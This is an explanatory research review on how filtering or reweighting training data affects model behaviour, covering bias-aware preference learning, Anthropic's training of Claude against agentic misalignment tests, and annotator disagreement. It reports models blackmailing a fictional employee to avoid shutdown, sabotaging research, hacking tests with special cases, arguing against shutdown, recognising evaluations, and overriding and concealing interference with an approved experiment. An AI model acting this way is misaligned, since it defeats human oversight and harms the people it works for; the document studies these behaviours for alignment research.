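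Some learning carried over between datasets. The model tuned on BRU gave the sound answer to 44.3% of 100 CogBias questions about anchoring, the tendency to stay close to the first number or idea one sees, compared with 37.7% for the untuned model. But random guessing between two answers would score 50%, and the untuned models all score below that. The reinforcement learning included a bonus for answers that a program could read as A or B, so part of the improvement over an untuned model may come from learning the format. Learning the format can't explain the difference from the models with a fixed β, which received the same bonus.

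The share of biased labels mattered a great deal, as the CogBias results show.

| Biased labels per sound label | Sound answers, β = 1 | Sound answers, β set by choice |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 47.9% | 82.7% |
| 3 | 1.8% | 67.6% |
| 5 | 1.8% | 53.5% |

When the researchers drew the number of biased labels at random for each question, the figures were 49.3% and 83.7%.

### How good the judge has to be

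The ChatGPT judge identified the more biased answer in 98% of BRU pairs. The Mistral judge identified it in 82.2% of CogBias pairs after the correction for reversed scores, but its accuracy varied by type of bias. In the 21 types where it was right more than 85% of the time, weighting by choice raised the share of sound answers by more than 80 percentage points compared with a fixed β. In the four types where it was right less than 55% of the time, the gain was one point or less. The average of 67.6% therefore combines types where the model learned the sound answer almost completely with types where it learned almost nothing.

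When the weights are effectively all-or-nothing, the judge has to be right more often than labelers fall for the trap, which here means more than 75% of the time. Judge accuracy was below 80% on every type that showed almost no improvement. With five biased labels for every sound one, the required accuracy rises to 83%, just above the judge's average. At that ratio, the share of sound answers fell to 53.5%.

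Horter and colleagues are more optimistic about weak judges, noting that performance did not get worse even where the judge was no better than chance. But the models they compared against gave the sound answer only 1.8% of the time, so performance could hardly have got worse. If the four types with poor judges started near that average, the tuned model gave the sound answer about 3% of the time on them, far less often than the untuned model does over all types. A developer with a poor judge would probably have done better to leave these questions out.

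They also added random noise to the judge's scores and recalculated β, without training new models. They took the average lead in β that sound labels had over biased ones when the judge was right, and divided it by the average deficit when the judge was wrong. This ratio fell from 1.84 to 1.12 as the judge's accuracy fell from 83% to 57%, and they took a value above 1 to mean that the weighting still helped. But the ratio compares averages, so it ignores how often the judge was wrong and the fact that there were three biased labels for each sound one. The results by type of bias are better evidence about weak judges, and they show that the judge's accuracy matters a lot.

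One argument for the method is that recognizing a bias may be easier than avoiding it. A small Mistral model picked out the biased answer 82% of the time, while a closely related model gave the sound answer only 42% of the time when asked the question directly. Part of that gap comes from the 20 annotated examples per bias, 580 in all, that the researchers used to decide when to reverse the judge's choices. Reversing a judge that is right 30% of the time makes it right 70% of the time, but knowing when to do so requires a sample of questions with known answers.

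### Testing the situation against the choice

The most direct comparison of the two kinds of weighting is an ablation on BRU, an experiment that removes parts of a method to see which ones matter. Horter and colleagues added a second score, D_s, the probability that the situation is one in which bias may be present, and used

β = σ(k · D_s · (c − D_f)),

with c as the threshold. Using the choice score alone, the tuned model gave 54.6% sound answers. Using both scores, it gave 50.2%. Using only the situation score, with D_f held at its average, it gave 9.4%, about the same as the 9.9% for β = 1. The researchers conclude that the situation score made results worse, and that a β based only on the situation may be weak because it discards sound choices made in the face of bias.

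The arm that used only the situation could not have succeeded. All four labels on a question share one situation, so they share one β. When the two answers have equal scores, the three biased labels push the model toward the biased answer with a total weight of 3β/2, while the sound label pushes the other way with β/2, so the biased answer wins at any positive β. The weights also couldn't shift training toward safer questions, because every question in the dataset had the same three-to-one split. Even a perfect detector of traps would have failed just as badly, so the 9.4% does not measure how useful a situation score is. The same applies to the main experiment's models with a fixed β or one random β per question.

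The difference between 54.6% and 50.2% is also weak evidence. BRU has only 21 test questions, so one question is worth 4.8 points, which is more than the difference between the two arms. The arm that used only the choice score got 54.6%, while the main method, which uses the same formula and appears to be the same method, got 49.2% in the main experiment. That gap is also larger than the one between the arms.

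The formula with both scores also doesn't reduce the weight of sound choices in risky situations. If a choice looks sound, c − D_f is positive and a higher situation score D_s raises its β, while a higher D_s lowers the β of a choice that looks biased. When D_s is zero, every label gets β = 0.5 whatever the labeler chose. D_s therefore determines how much the judge's assessment of the choice affects β.

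A developer who recognizes traps from the situation would be more likely to delete them. Every question in these datasets is a trap, so deleting them all leaves no training data and the result is the untuned model, which gave 42.4% sound answers on CogBias and about 41% on BRU. Deletion would have beaten the situation-only arm by more than 30 points. The fair estimate of what the sound labels and the judge together add is the improvement over the untuned model, which is 25 points on CogBias, with the caveat about format, and an uncertain 8 points on BRU.

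Even those gains may have come mostly from the judge rather than the labels. Every question had the same four labels, so only the judge's scores could help the learner distinguish which answer was sound on one question and not on another. With equal numbers of biased and sound labels, the tuned model reached 82.7%, close to the judge's 82.2% on validation questions. With more biased labels, it did worse than the judge. This suggests that training directly on the judge's verdicts, without simulated raters, could have worked as well or better. Horter and colleagues don't report that baseline, so their results can't show that a sound choice in a trap adds useful information beyond the judge's scores.

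Real raters could provide evidence that the simulated ones could not. A person who avoids the Linda fallacy may also explain why, or may have a record of good answers on similar questions, and their choice is evidence independent of the judge's opinion. In a dataset with only one label per question, a quarter of the questions would have a sound label if the three-to-one ratio of biased to sound choices held, and a good judge could pick these out.

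### What a mixed dataset could show

Most training sets contain ordinary questions as well as traps, and in those sets, giving all labels from the same situation the same weight can change the outcome. Suppose a reward model has to learn whether accuracy or length matters more. In 100 easy pairs, labelers choose between an accurate answer and a longer, less accurate one, and they choose the accurate answer 90 times. Another 300 pairs offer the same choice on subjects the labelers don't understand, and they choose the accurate answer only 60 times. The table compares a situation-based filter with a judge that deletes the labels it rejects in both groups.

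| Treatment | Labels for accuracy | Labels for length | Share for accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Keep everything | 150 | 250 | 38% |
| Give hard pairs a weight of 0.1 | 96 | 34 | 74% |
| Drop hard pairs | 90 | 10 | 90% |
| Judge right 60% of the time | 90 | 100 | 47% |
| Judge right 80% of the time | 120 | 50 | 71% |
| Judge right 95% of the time | 142.5 | 12.5 | 92% |

Dropping the hard pairs works well here because the model can learn the same thing from the easy ones. The judge has to be correct about 94% of the time to do better than dropping them. This is one way Singhal and colleagues' method could make a reward model give factuality more weight, even though a shared weight did not help with Horter's simulated raters.

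The result changes if the easy pairs don't distinguish accuracy from some other quality. Suppose the accurate answer in the easy pairs is also the longer one. The labels on these pairs then fit a preference for either accuracy or length, and only the hard pairs can separate the two. Without the hard pairs, the reward model couldn't learn the difference, so a developer would need the 60 labels that favor accuracy and some way to recognize them.

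A fair test of the two approaches would mix traps with ordinary questions, use labels from real people, and compare at least four treatments: keeping everything, dropping the traps, weighting by choice, and training on the judge's verdicts alone. It would also score the trained models separately on new traps and new ordinary questions, since dropping traps could help on one and hurt on the other.

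### Judges without an answer key

The questions in BRU and CogBias have accepted answers, so developers can use them to check and correct the judge. Many tasks that developers care about have no accepted answers. In *TASTE*, Baig, Joren and Benton (2026) tested whether language models can choose the better of two AI safety research proposals, using experienced researchers' preferences as the standard. The best model they tested, Anthropic's Fable 5, agreed with the researchers on 60% of 92 pairs, and the others were close to the 50% expected by chance. With so few pairs, each model's figure is uncertain by roughly 10 points either way. Baig and colleagues estimate that another researcher would agree 77% of the time.

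Suppose that biased labels outnumber sound ones by 75 to 25 in a set of 100. A judge that is 60% accurate would keep 15 of the sound labels and 30 of the biased ones. Filtering would reduce the biased share only from three quarters to two thirds, and it would discard more than half of the labels.

The errors Baig and colleagues found are also systematic. Reversing the order of two proposals changed some models' stated probabilities by up to 25 percentage points. When both proposals answered the same research question, the models put too much weight on how closely each one answered it, despite instructions not to. Removing the question from the prompt raised their accuracy on these pairs by 17 points, though there were only 18 pairs. More examples did not reliably help, because the models often learned shortcuts from them, such as which techniques a particular researcher liked. A judge with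 biases like these would tend to keep rejecting the same kinds of sound choice, so collecting more labels would not average out its errors.

However, the researchers' own preferences are an unreliable standard. Ten researchers rated 135 proposals and discussed their disagreements in pairs. Before discussion, their agreement with researchers outside their pair was 53%, close to chance, and discussion alone did not raise it. Agreement was 68% among judgments that a researcher made with strong confidence after discussion. Baig and colleagues then kept only pairs of proposals whose scores differed by at least two points out of five, so the 60% and 77% both refer to the clearest cases. Experts agreed too little on the excluded pairs of proposals for anyone to measure how good a judge is, and these may include the hard cases where a developer would most want the judge's help.

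A commenter on the LessWrong post about *TASTE* objected that neither the researchers nor Fable 5 had enough time to form a considered opinion. The commenter estimated that the researchers spent about ten minutes on each proposal, including discussion, and said that Fable 5 wrote little and could not search the web. Fable 5's agreement did rise with effort, from 48% at its lowest setting to 60% at its highest. Some of the disagreement between researchers came from misreading a proposal, so more careful reading might also have improved the standard they set.

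Results differ when models are judged by experiments instead of by agreement with experts. *TasteVal* (Sherburn, 2026) gave 20 models and 24 human experts eight open-ended AI research problems, and measured how much computing they needed to reach a given score by designing experiments and interpreting the results. The best model, Opus 5.5, was 2.3 times as efficient as the best human attempts, with a confidence interval from 1.15 to 4.37. *TasteVal* tested different models from TASTE and a different skill, since models could try ideas and learn from failures. But the result suggests that low agreement with experts does not always mean poor judgment, and that developers should check a judge against outcomes where they can.

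Where no outcomes are available, a developer can try to improve the labels, for example by sending questions to suitable experts or, at least for labels given with strong confidence, by using a discussion step like the one in TASTE. The developer can also try to model the labelers better. *Modeling Human Beliefs about AI Behavior for Scalable Oversight* (Lang and Forré, 2025) does this by modeling what the evaluator believed the AI system was doing. If an evaluator praised a program because they thought it had passed its tests, the praise is evidence that they value passing tests, even if the program failed. Under this approach, a mistaken label can still be evidence of the person's values, so there is less reason to filter it out.

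### Replacing a preference with a judgment

A judge that lowers β for a person's choice overrules that person, and Horter and colleagues acknowledge that letting a language model decide what is true despite explicit feedback risks paternalism. They ask what it means to recover a "true" preference that someone neither expressed nor chose. They respond that they reinterpret feedback only where long-running psychological experiments have shown that people choose less rationally. They add that mental shortcuts can help people by saving effort, but a model that learns these shortcuts passes them on to users who may accept its answers without much question.

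This defense works well for the Linda problem, which has a correct answer under the rules of probability, but it is weaker for choices that depend on values. People tend to mind losing an amount of money more than they enjoy gaining it, and a judge trained on the psychology of bias might mark down someone who prefers the more cautious of two investment plans. That person may be making a mistake or may want to avoid losses, and the judge can't tell which from the choice alone.

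The formula that produced the main results uses only D_f, so nothing in it limits it to well-studied biases. The version that uses both D_f and D_s comes closer to the defense. It counts all choices equally when D_s is zero and gives the judge nearly full control when D_s is high. On BRU, where every question was a trap, that version did about as well as the one without D_s, given the size of the test. Any advantage would appear on ordinary questions of taste, which neither dataset contained.

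## Training Claude on situations built to tempt it

Each label in the bias experiments was a choice between two answers. Developers also train models on whole written responses, and a filter can then check only the decision in a response. Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, ran into this problem when it tried to stop Claude from blackmailing people in tests.

### The tests and a gap in safety training

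*Teaching Claude Why* (Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues, 2026) describes tests that give a model a fictional job, a goal and an unethical way to reach the goal. In one, Claude handles email and has the goal of serving American interests. It learns from the emails that an employee named Kyle is about to shut it down and that he is having an affair. Claude can blackmail Kyle by threatening to expose the affair, or let the shutdown go ahead. Another test offers a chance to sabotage research, and a third offers a chance to frame someone for crimes. Anthropic's *Teaching Claude why*, a shorter account of the same work, reports that Claude Opus 4, a 2025 model, chose blackmail up to 96% of the time.

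Kutasov and colleagues now think it more likely that training failed to cover such behavior than that it accidentally rewarded it. Almost all of Claude 4's safety training consisted of chats in which the model had no tools, such as an email account. They think a model in an unfamiliar situation falls back on what it learned from its original training text, which includes many stories about badly behaved AIs. In line with this, Claude Sonnet 4 misbehaved more when the AI in the scenario had a name other than Claude.

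Nobody had deliberately filtered out situations with tools, but their absence had the effect one would expect from a filter that reduces coverage. When the researchers added tool descriptions and more varied instructions to existing safety exercises, the model improved slightly faster on the tests during reinforcement learning. The users' requests stayed the same, and the tools didn't help with them. But some of the new instructions included arguments that a harmful request was acceptable, so the exercises may have become harder as well as more varied.

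### Keeping only the responses in which Claude declined

The researchers first tried training on situations like those in the tests. They had Claude write tens of thousands of scenarios with a strong goal and an unethical way to achieve it, and collected its responses to them. A language model judge then kept only the responses in which the assistant declined the temptation. This is choice-based filtering, with Claude as the labeler. After fine-tuning on about 10,000 of these transcripts, Claude Sonnet 4's average rate of misbehavior on the three tests fell only from 22% to 15%.

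Filtering by scores from the reward model Anthropic used for RLHF worked even worse. Kutasov and colleagues believe this reward model, like Claude at the time, was poor at judging how an AI should behave in such situations.

The small improvement is less surprising because the model already declined most of the time. If Claude resisted the training scenarios as often as the tests, 78% of its responses were acceptable before any filtering, whereas only 15% of the labels in the Linda problem were correct. Training a model on a choice it already usually makes teaches it little, so the result is weak evidence about the value of sound choices when a strong trap makes them rare.

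The filter also checked very little of each transcript. The 10,000 transcripts contained about 30 million tokens (word fragments), or about 3,000 each. Supervised fine-tuning trains a model to reproduce the assistant's whole response, including everything before and after the decision. In one transcript, an AI that assesses damage to ships could sabotage a rival system. In the published passage, the AI dwells on the rival's failures and the threat to its own goals, then rejects sabotage near the end because it would compromise its integrity and might create unpredictable risks. A judge that checks only whether the AI gave in to temptation would accept this response.

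Kutasov and colleagues then added an instruction to the prompt while Claude was responding and removed it before training. In the best version, they told the assistant to think carefully about the role of AI agents, admit uncertainty, oppose deception and leave final decisions to humans. They again kept only responses in which Claude resisted the temptation, but these now discussed ethics and values at more length. The rate of misbehavior fell from 15% to about 3%, and to about 1% when they increased the dataset from roughly 29 million to 85 million tokens. The number of transcripts doesn't explain the first drop, because the researchers got similar results when they repeated part of the comparison with exactly 8,000 transcripts in each dataset.

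The reasoning in these responses was an explanation addressed to the user. The researchers had turned off the separate reasoning Claude can do before it responds.

### Correct answers that teach a bad habit

Training on correct choices can even make behavior worse. Azarbal and colleagues (2025), in *Training a Reward Hacker Despite Perfect Labels*, gave OpenAI's GPT-4o-mini programming problems with several test cases, one of which was wrong. A program could pass every test only by making a special exception for the wrong one, which the researchers counted as a hack. They told the model to pass the tests even if that required such an exception, and it hacked 28% of the time.

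The researchers sampled ten attempts at each problem and kept only honest solutions. A judge model checked these, and the researchers inspected many by hand, removing two or three hacks that the judge had missed. They then removed the instruction that encouraged hacking from the prompts and fine-tuned GPT-4o-mini on the remaining 146 examples. The trained model hacked more often than the original on new problems of the same kind. Training on the honest solutions reduced hacking when the researchers kept the instruction in the prompts.

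The likely cause is the reasoning before each solution. The model mentioned the test cases in half of its reasoning texts, stated an intention to pass them in 32%, and identified one as wrong in 20%. In one example, it considers adding code to satisfy the incorrect tests and then writes the correct function. The training data omit the instruction that prompted these thoughts, so the model appears to bring up passing the tests unprompted.

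The effect depended on how the model behaved before training. The same data made GPT-4o hack more but made GPT-4.1 and GPT-4.1-mini, which already hacked often, hack less. A commenter on the post suggested that the honest endings have the larger effect on a model that already thinks about hacking, while the reasoning has the larger effect on a model that rarely does. For every model, removing the instruction led to more hacking than keeping it.

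Another commenter pointed out that the filter may also have changed the mix of problems. A filter for honest solutions keeps more of the problems that offer little opportunity to hack, so filtering by the model's choices can also filter the situations it trains on. Sampling several attempts per problem reduces this effect. If the model hacks a problem 90% of the time, a single attempt has a 10% chance of being honest, but ten attempts have a 65% chance of including at least one honest solution.

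Azarbal and colleagues did not train a model on the solutions alone, which would directly test whether the model learns the habit from the reasoning. They agreed with commenters that this experiment would be valuable. They found the effect only in this programming task and a multiple-choice version of it.

Anthropic's temporary instruction works the same way with the opposite aim. It draws out careful ethical reasoning, which the model learns to produce without the instruction. Azarbal and collaborators later developed this idea into a training method that generates responses under prompts that discourage misbehavior, then trains on them under prompts that are more tolerant of it. Kutasov and colleagues similarly report that training on well-behaved responses reduced misbehavior more when an instruction to be ruthless preceded them. A response can therefore teach a model different things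 depending on the prompt that accompanies it in training, and a filter based only on the final choice will miss this.

### Giving advice about someone else's dilemma

Kutasov and colleagues also built a dataset that looked much less like the tests. In this "difficult advice" data, a user faces an ethical dilemma and Claude gives advice. In a published example, a security architect for a power grid asks whether automated defenses should be able to affect more than 10% of the network without human approval. The 10% limit dates from an incident in which an automated response cut power to 47,000 customers, but attackers have begun to exploit the delay while defenses wait for approval. Claude declines to choose a new limit. It asks what caused the earlier outage, and suggests speeding up approvals and allowing automatic action where the effects are easy to reverse.

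Claude wrote both sides of these conversations. It invented scenarios and drafted the user's message from sections of Anthropic's constitution, a document that describes how Claude should think and behave. It then revised the message and wrote a response under a temporary instruction. Finally, it reread the conversation alongside the relevant section of the constitution and rewrote the response to follow that section more closely.

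About 3 million tokens of this data reduced misbehavior as much as 85 million tokens of temptation scenarios. The researchers also left out individual steps to see which ones mattered.

| Training data for Claude Sonnet 4 | Misbehavior on the tests |
|---|---|
| No additional training | 22% |
| Temptation scenarios, declined | 15% |
| Temptation scenarios, declined with ethical reasoning | about 3% |
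| The same, with about 85 million tokens | about 1% |
| Difficult advice, about 3 million tokens | about 1% |
| Difficult advice, user's message not revised | 2% |
| Difficult advice, response not rewritten | 19% |

The last row shows that difficult situations alone did very little. Even training on responses written under a good instruction lowered the rate by only three points from the original 22%. A temporary instruction had been enough to reach 3% with the temptation scenarios, but that dataset was about ten times as large and much closer to the tests.

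Rewriting also differs from filtering, which can only select good responses that already exist and that the filter can identify. Kutasov and colleagues kept the hard situations and improved the responses by the standard of the constitution. Much of the useful information may therefore have come from the constitution and the model that rewrote the responses, just as the judge may have supplied most of it in Horter's experiments.

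The model trained on difficult advice also had the best overall score on an older version of Anthropic's automated alignment assessment, which covers many kinds of misbehavior. Training on the temptation scenarios reduced misbehavior on the three similar tests but did not improve results on this wider assessment. Anthropic's released models show a similar pattern. Claude Sonnet 4.5, which Anthropic trained on temptation scenarios, almost never blackmailed anyone in the tests, but it misbehaved in unfamiliar situations far more often than Claude Opus 4.5, which had no such training. This comparison is only suggestive because the two models differ in many other ways.

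### Difficulty, response quality and similarity to the test

These results are a reason to keep ethically difficult situations in training data. A filter that removed every prompt in which breaking a rule looks attractive would have deleted most of both datasets, including the responses that reduced misbehavior to 1%. But the results also weaken the claim that examples of sound choices in hard situations are valuable in themselves, because training on thousands of them lowered the misbehavior rate by only seven percentage points.

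The experiments can't show how much the difficulty contributed, because the advice data differ from the first temptation dataset in who faces the dilemma, how good the responses are and how closely the situations resemble the tests. They lack a comparison with ordinary advice questions whose responses were rewritten just as carefully. If training on those questions also brought the rate down to 1%, the difficulty of the situations would have been irrelevant.

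Another Anthropic experiment suggests that a model can learn a good deal without examples of resisting temptation. Kutasov and colleagues trained a model on documents about the constitution and fictional stories about well-behaved AIs, none aimed at the test scenarios. Many of the stories described ordinary but challenging conversations. The blackmail rate fell from 65% to 19%. This experiment had a different starting point and measured only blackmail, so its figures aren't comparable with those in the table.

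Google DeepMind's *Why Do Naive SFT Filters for Safety Properties Fail* (2026) separates the effect of situations from the effect of responses more clearly. The researchers took 10,000 prompts from the training data of Olmo, an open language model, and fine-tuned an early version of Gemini 3 Flash on different responses to them. The model trained on responses from Gemini 3.1 Pro committed blackmail in a test like Anthropic's, while the one trained on the responses in Olmo's data, which came from two other models, mostly did not.

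They then looked at the 540 prompts where at least one of the two responses involved role-play. Replacing Gemini's responses with Olmo's on these prompts alone removed the blackmail, while deleting the same prompts had almost no effect. Google DeepMind suggests that after deletion, the model still learns the behavior from milder versions of it in the remaining data. A good response to the same prompt gives the model something else to learn. *Data Filtering Works a Lot Worse Than You Would Expect* (Rosser and Lee, 2026) likewise reports that removing the examples that display a trait, such as using bold text or telling users that their feelings are valid, often changes the trained model very little.

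The role-play prompts may not be special, because nearly every replacement the Google DeepMind researchers tried affected blackmail. In one, they used Gemini's responses for 89 prompts from a safety dataset that Gemini, Olmo or both had refused, and Olmo's responses for everything else. This increased blackmail, although the 89 prompts made up less than 1% of the data. As in Azarbal's experiment, responses can carry a tendency that is hard to detect from the decisions in them.

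### Do the reasons matter, or just the extra text?

de la Fuente and Conmy (2026), in *Shared SFT Lessons Across Alignment, Model Organisms, and Toy Models*, tested a small version of Anthropic's idea on open Qwen models. They trained a model to put its final answers to maths questions in a box and checked whether it did the same for other questions, such as requests for gift advice. Training on examples alone produced boxed answers to 10.3% of the other questions. When each training response began with a sentence saying that the model always boxes its final answer, the figure rose to 94.5%.

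But a neutral sentence saying only that the question was one of a larger set raised it to 62.5%. Other neutral sentences gave between 21.5% and 62.5%, and the researchers have no explanation for this. Kutasov and colleagues report no equivalent check, such as adding the same amount of text on a subject other than ethics. So some of the improvement from 15% to 3% could come from changes in the responses other than better reasoning.

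A second experiment by de la Fuente and Conmy is closer to Anthropic's. They trained models on advice about subjects such as food and pest control, keeping the practical recommendation the same while changing the reasons for it. Models trained on reasons based on animal welfare later showed more concern for animals than models trained on ordinary practical reasons. The method also works for undesirable traits. Models argued most strongly against being shut down after training on responses that explained most fully why their continued operation mattered.

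They also found that later training can undo such lessons. They took a Qwen model that other researchers had fine-tuned to behave better in scenarios like Anthropic's, and trained it further on harmless, unrelated examples. At the worst point, it had lost 88% of its improvement. A version first trained on documents about the desired principles lost 39%. Each figure comes from a single training run. In Anthropic's experiments, the improvements lasted through further reinforcement learning, but that training was aimed at preventing harmful behavior.

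### When the model recognizes the test

A low score on these tests might also mean that the model knows it is being tested. Claude Haiku 4.5, the other released model that Anthropic trained on temptation scenarios, often said it was being tested. Anthropic declined to report full results because it did not trust them to represent behavior in real situations, according to a passage from the model's system card quoted by the programmer Simon Willison. In a later summary, Anthropic nevertheless counted Haiku 4.5 as its first model with a perfect score.

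For Claude Opus 4.5, Anthropic removed all prompts resembling the temptation tests from training and used dilemmas faced by users instead. It filtered prompts by situation to keep the model from learning to recognize tests. *Thoughts On Evaluation Awareness in Claude Opus 4.5*, a commentary published the day the model was released, welcomes the change and argues that developers should never train on artificial temptations if they also use them for testing.

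The change only partly succeeded. An early version of Opus 4.5 mentioned less often than Sonnet 4.5 that it was being tested, but by the end of training the two were about level. Anthropic suspects that teaching Claude to think about the motives behind a user's request also led it to consider whether the request was a test. When researchers suppressed the model's internal signals of being tested, its behavior did not change on the research sabotage and framing tests, and blackmail rose slightly in some versions of the experiment. This suggests that recognizing the test explains little of the improvement, although Anthropic no longer treats these tests as its main evidence.

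By 2026 the original scenarios had also become too easy to reveal differences between models. *Narration-of-Thought* (2026) reran the blackmail scenario and a corporate espionage scenario on four models from Anthropic, OpenAI and xAI. None of them took the harmful action, although each condition had only three runs. The paper attributes the result to developers having trained against scenarios that had long been public, and calls for harder, less familiar ones.

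*Agentic Misalignment in Summer 2026* (Lynch, Hughes and colleagues, 2026) describes new scenarios of this kind. In one, an AI agent at a research company objects to an experiment its human colleagues have approved. Claude Opus 4.5 blocked or altered the experiment without permission in 8 of 20 runs, and the later Opus 4.6 did so in 13. Both models told their colleagues what they had done, while Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro hid its interference in 11 of 20 runs. The researchers refined the scenario partly by testing it on Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, so the rates aren't a fair ranking of the models. They do show that a model can reject blackmail every time and still override people in a situation its training did not cover.

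## Items on which annotators disagree

Anthropic could check Claude's responses against its constitution. Most labeling projects have no such standard, so they ask several people to label each item (a labeled situation) and treat disagreement as a warning sign. Counting votes is easy and needs neither an answer key nor a judge, so low agreement has become a common reason to drop an item.

Annotators may disagree because some made a mistake, because the item is ambiguous, or because groups of people judge by different standards. If mistakes caused the disagreement, deleting the item removes some wrong labels, but the vote doesn't show who was wrong, and the minority may have been right. If the item is ambiguous, deleting it keeps the model from learning about the ambiguity. If groups judge by different standards, deleting the item removes evidence of that difference.

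### The case for removing hard items

The usual measure of agreement is Cohen's κ,

κ = (P_A − P_E)/(1 − P_E),

where P_A is the share of items on which two annotators agree and P_E is the share on which they would agree by chance. Two annotators who agree on 90% of items, when chance would give 50%, have a κ of 0.8. Computational linguists long treated 0.8 as good and 0.67 as the lowest acceptable value. Above the threshold they kept the whole dataset and settled disagreements by majority vote, discussion or an expert's decision. Below it they discarded everything.

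*Reliability Measurement without Limits* (Reidsma and Carletta, 2008) showed that this threshold can be misleading. The study simulated 3,000 examples with known true labels, corrupted the labels as a careless or biased annotator might, and trained a neural network on 2,000 of them. Random errors had little effect on what the network learned, and it scored better against the true labels than against the corrupted ones. When the simulated annotator overused one label, the network learned to overuse it too. Testing it on labels from the same annotator then made it look more accurate than it was. If the input strongly predicted the true label, this overestimate occurred only when κ was below about 0.55, but if the input was a weak predictor, it could occur even when κ was above 0.8.

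Reidsma and Carletta advised looking for patterns in the disagreements. For example, if one annotator's labels predict the other's on the items where they disagree, the errors are probably not random. Reidsma and Carletta did not test whether deleting items would help.

A year later, Beigman Klebanov and Beigman proposed a model of where such errors occur in *From Annotator Agreement to Noise Models*. All annotators agree on easy items, and on hard items each annotator flips a coin, which may be biased towards one label. Two fair coins match half the time, so two annotators would agree by chance on about half of the hard items. If they agree on 900 of 1,000 items, up to 125 of those 900 (13.8%) could be chance matches under the model, at 95% confidence. Five fair coins all match only 6% of the time. If five annotators all agree on 660 of 1,000 items, at most 5% of those 660 would be chance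 matches, even though κ would be only about 0.64. A dataset with low overall agreement can therefore contain a large, clean subset.

Beigman and Beigman Klebanov recommended testing algorithms only on items on which annotators agree. In *Learning with Annotation Noise* (2009), they extended the argument to training. They define *hard case bias* as the share of easy test items that a model gets wrong because of hard items in its training data. Unlike random mistakes, hard items may cluster in one region, where their coin-flip labels can shift the boundary the model draws between two categories.

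How far the boundary shifts depends on the learning algorithm. If the algorithm minimizes the number of training errors, the worst-case bias shrinks in proportion to 1/√N as the number of items N grows. With 10,000 items, 15% of them hard, the bias could still be about 1%. The voted perceptron, which was popular at the time, moves its boundary further when it misclassifies an item far from the boundary. If the hard items all lie far out on the positive side, those with negative labels keep moving the boundary across easy positive items. In a simplified version of the algorithm, the resulting error rate doesn't shrink no matter how large the dataset becomes. Beigman and Beigman Klebanov suggest removing as many hard items as possible from the training data. But their model assumes that labels on hard items are coin flips, so removing those items can't lose any information.

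Beigman Klebanov and Beigman (2014), in *Difficult Cases*, tested the idea on real labels. Twenty annotators read ten texts and marked whether each new word was related to an earlier one. The researchers called a word easy if at least 17 annotators found a link or at most two did, very hard if 9 to 11 did, and hard otherwise. Easy words made up 54% of the total. The researchers then trained a simple classifier on different mixtures of these words, repeating the experiment 25 times with new random splits.

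| Training data | Accuracy on easy items | Accuracy on hard items |
|---|---|---|
| Easy | 78.1% | 64.3% |
| Easy and hard | 76.4% | 65.4% |
| Easy, hard and very hard | 76.1% | 65.0% |
| Easy and a sample of 100 hard | 77.9% | 64.5% |
| Hard | 62.0% | 62.6% |

Adding all the hard items lowered accuracy on easy items by 1.7 points and raised it on hard items by 1.1 points. Both differences were statistically significant. Training on easy items also worked better for hard items than training on hard items did.

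The classifier had only two inputs, a score for how often words occur in similar contexts and a score for how closely a dictionary database connects them. The dictionary score sometimes linked words through irrelevant rare meanings. It connected "deck", in a text about an observation deck, to "buy", because a deck can be a packet of illegal drugs and to buy someone can mean to bribe them. Training on hard items made the classifier give this score less weight. It then made fewer false links among the easy words, but it also missed real ones, such as between "stall" and "market". The classifier had no input that could distinguish a relevant rare meaning from an irrelevant one, so the harm came partly from its own limits. A model given the whole text might learn the distinction from the same labels.

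In *Noise or additional information?*, Jamison and Gurevych (2015) tried filtering on five tasks. They compared training on one combined label per item with dropping the items that had the lowest agreement, dropping many more items, and using *soft labels*, which keep the conflicting labels and weight them by their share of the votes. The table gives correlations for political bias and sadness, and F1 scores, a measure of accuracy, for the other tasks.

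| Task | Combined label | Mild filter | Strict filter | Soft labels |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Political bias in sentences | 0.236 | 0.231 | 0.140 | 0.223 |
| Reducing words to their stems | 0.797 | 0.796 | not tested | 0.766 |
| Whether one sentence implies another | 0.513 | 0.543 | 0.499 | 0.499 |
| Parts of speech in tweets | 0.790 | 0.810 | 0.771 | 0.789 |
| Sadness of headlines | 0.446 | 0.453 | 0.326 | 0.450 |

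Mild filtering significantly improved the overall score on the last three tasks. It helped on political bias only for hard test items, where the correlation rose from 0.144 to 0.210. Strict filtering did worse than no filtering wherever the researchers tried it, because it left too little training data. They conclude that the best strategy is to remove items with low agreement.

Unlike in the 2014 experiment, filtering helped most on hard test items. This is good evidence that low-agreement labels can be mostly noise, although some of the datasets were very small. The headline task had only 100 headlines, 20 of them hard. Also, when Jamison and Gurevych had several candidates for the mild cutoff, they chose among them by performance on hard items in separate development data.

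Their result for soft labels is less informative. On two of the tasks they used support vector machines, classifiers that learn to pick a category rather than estimate a probability. If six annotators vote for one category and four for the other, the classifier's loss is smallest when it confidently picks the majority category. The soft label still pulls the classifier towards that category, but only a fifth as strongly as a unanimous vote would. They also scored every method against a single label per item, so a model gained nothing by predicting how annotators would split.

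### A vote of six to four

Suppose six of ten annotators label a comment offensive and four do not. A developer can delete the comment, keep the majority label, use a soft label of 60%, or train a separate model of each annotator.

| Treatment | Prediction that best fits this comment | Information lost |
|---|---|---|
| Deletion | None | All ten votes |
| Majority vote | 100% offensive | The four votes for "no" |
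| Soft label | 60% offensive | Who voted which way |
| Separate annotator models | 100% for six people, 0% for four | None of the votes |

For a model that predicts a probability p of "offensive", the loss on the soft label is

−0.6 ln p − 0.4 ln(1 − p),

which is smallest at p = 0.6. With the majority label the loss is −ln p, which keeps falling as p approaches 1. At p = 0.5, the majority label pushes the model towards "offensive" five times as hard as the soft label does. Training on the ten votes as separate examples gives the same average loss as the soft label.

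The best treatment depends on why the annotators disagree. If the four people who said no made a mistake, the majority label is correct, and the soft label makes the model less confident than it should be. If the comment is misleading and those four are right, the model learns the error from the majority label, and the soft label still favors the wrong answer, though less strongly. Separate models keep the four correct votes, but the developer still has to decide whose model to trust. If the four belong to a group that judges such comments differently, separate models can predict how each group would judge a new comment, while a model trained on soft labels can only predict the overall split.

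Ten votes also give only a rough estimate of how people would split. If 60% of all possible annotators would say yes, the share in a sample of ten has a standard error of about 15 percentage points. Even if 80% would say yes, a sample of ten will contain exactly six yes votes about 9% of the time. ChaosNLI, a dataset for judging how two pieces of text relate, has 100 labels per item, which reduces the standard error to about 5 points. With the five or ten labels that Jamison and Gurevych describe as typical, a filter based on agreement will delete some fairly clear items by chance and keep some contested ones.

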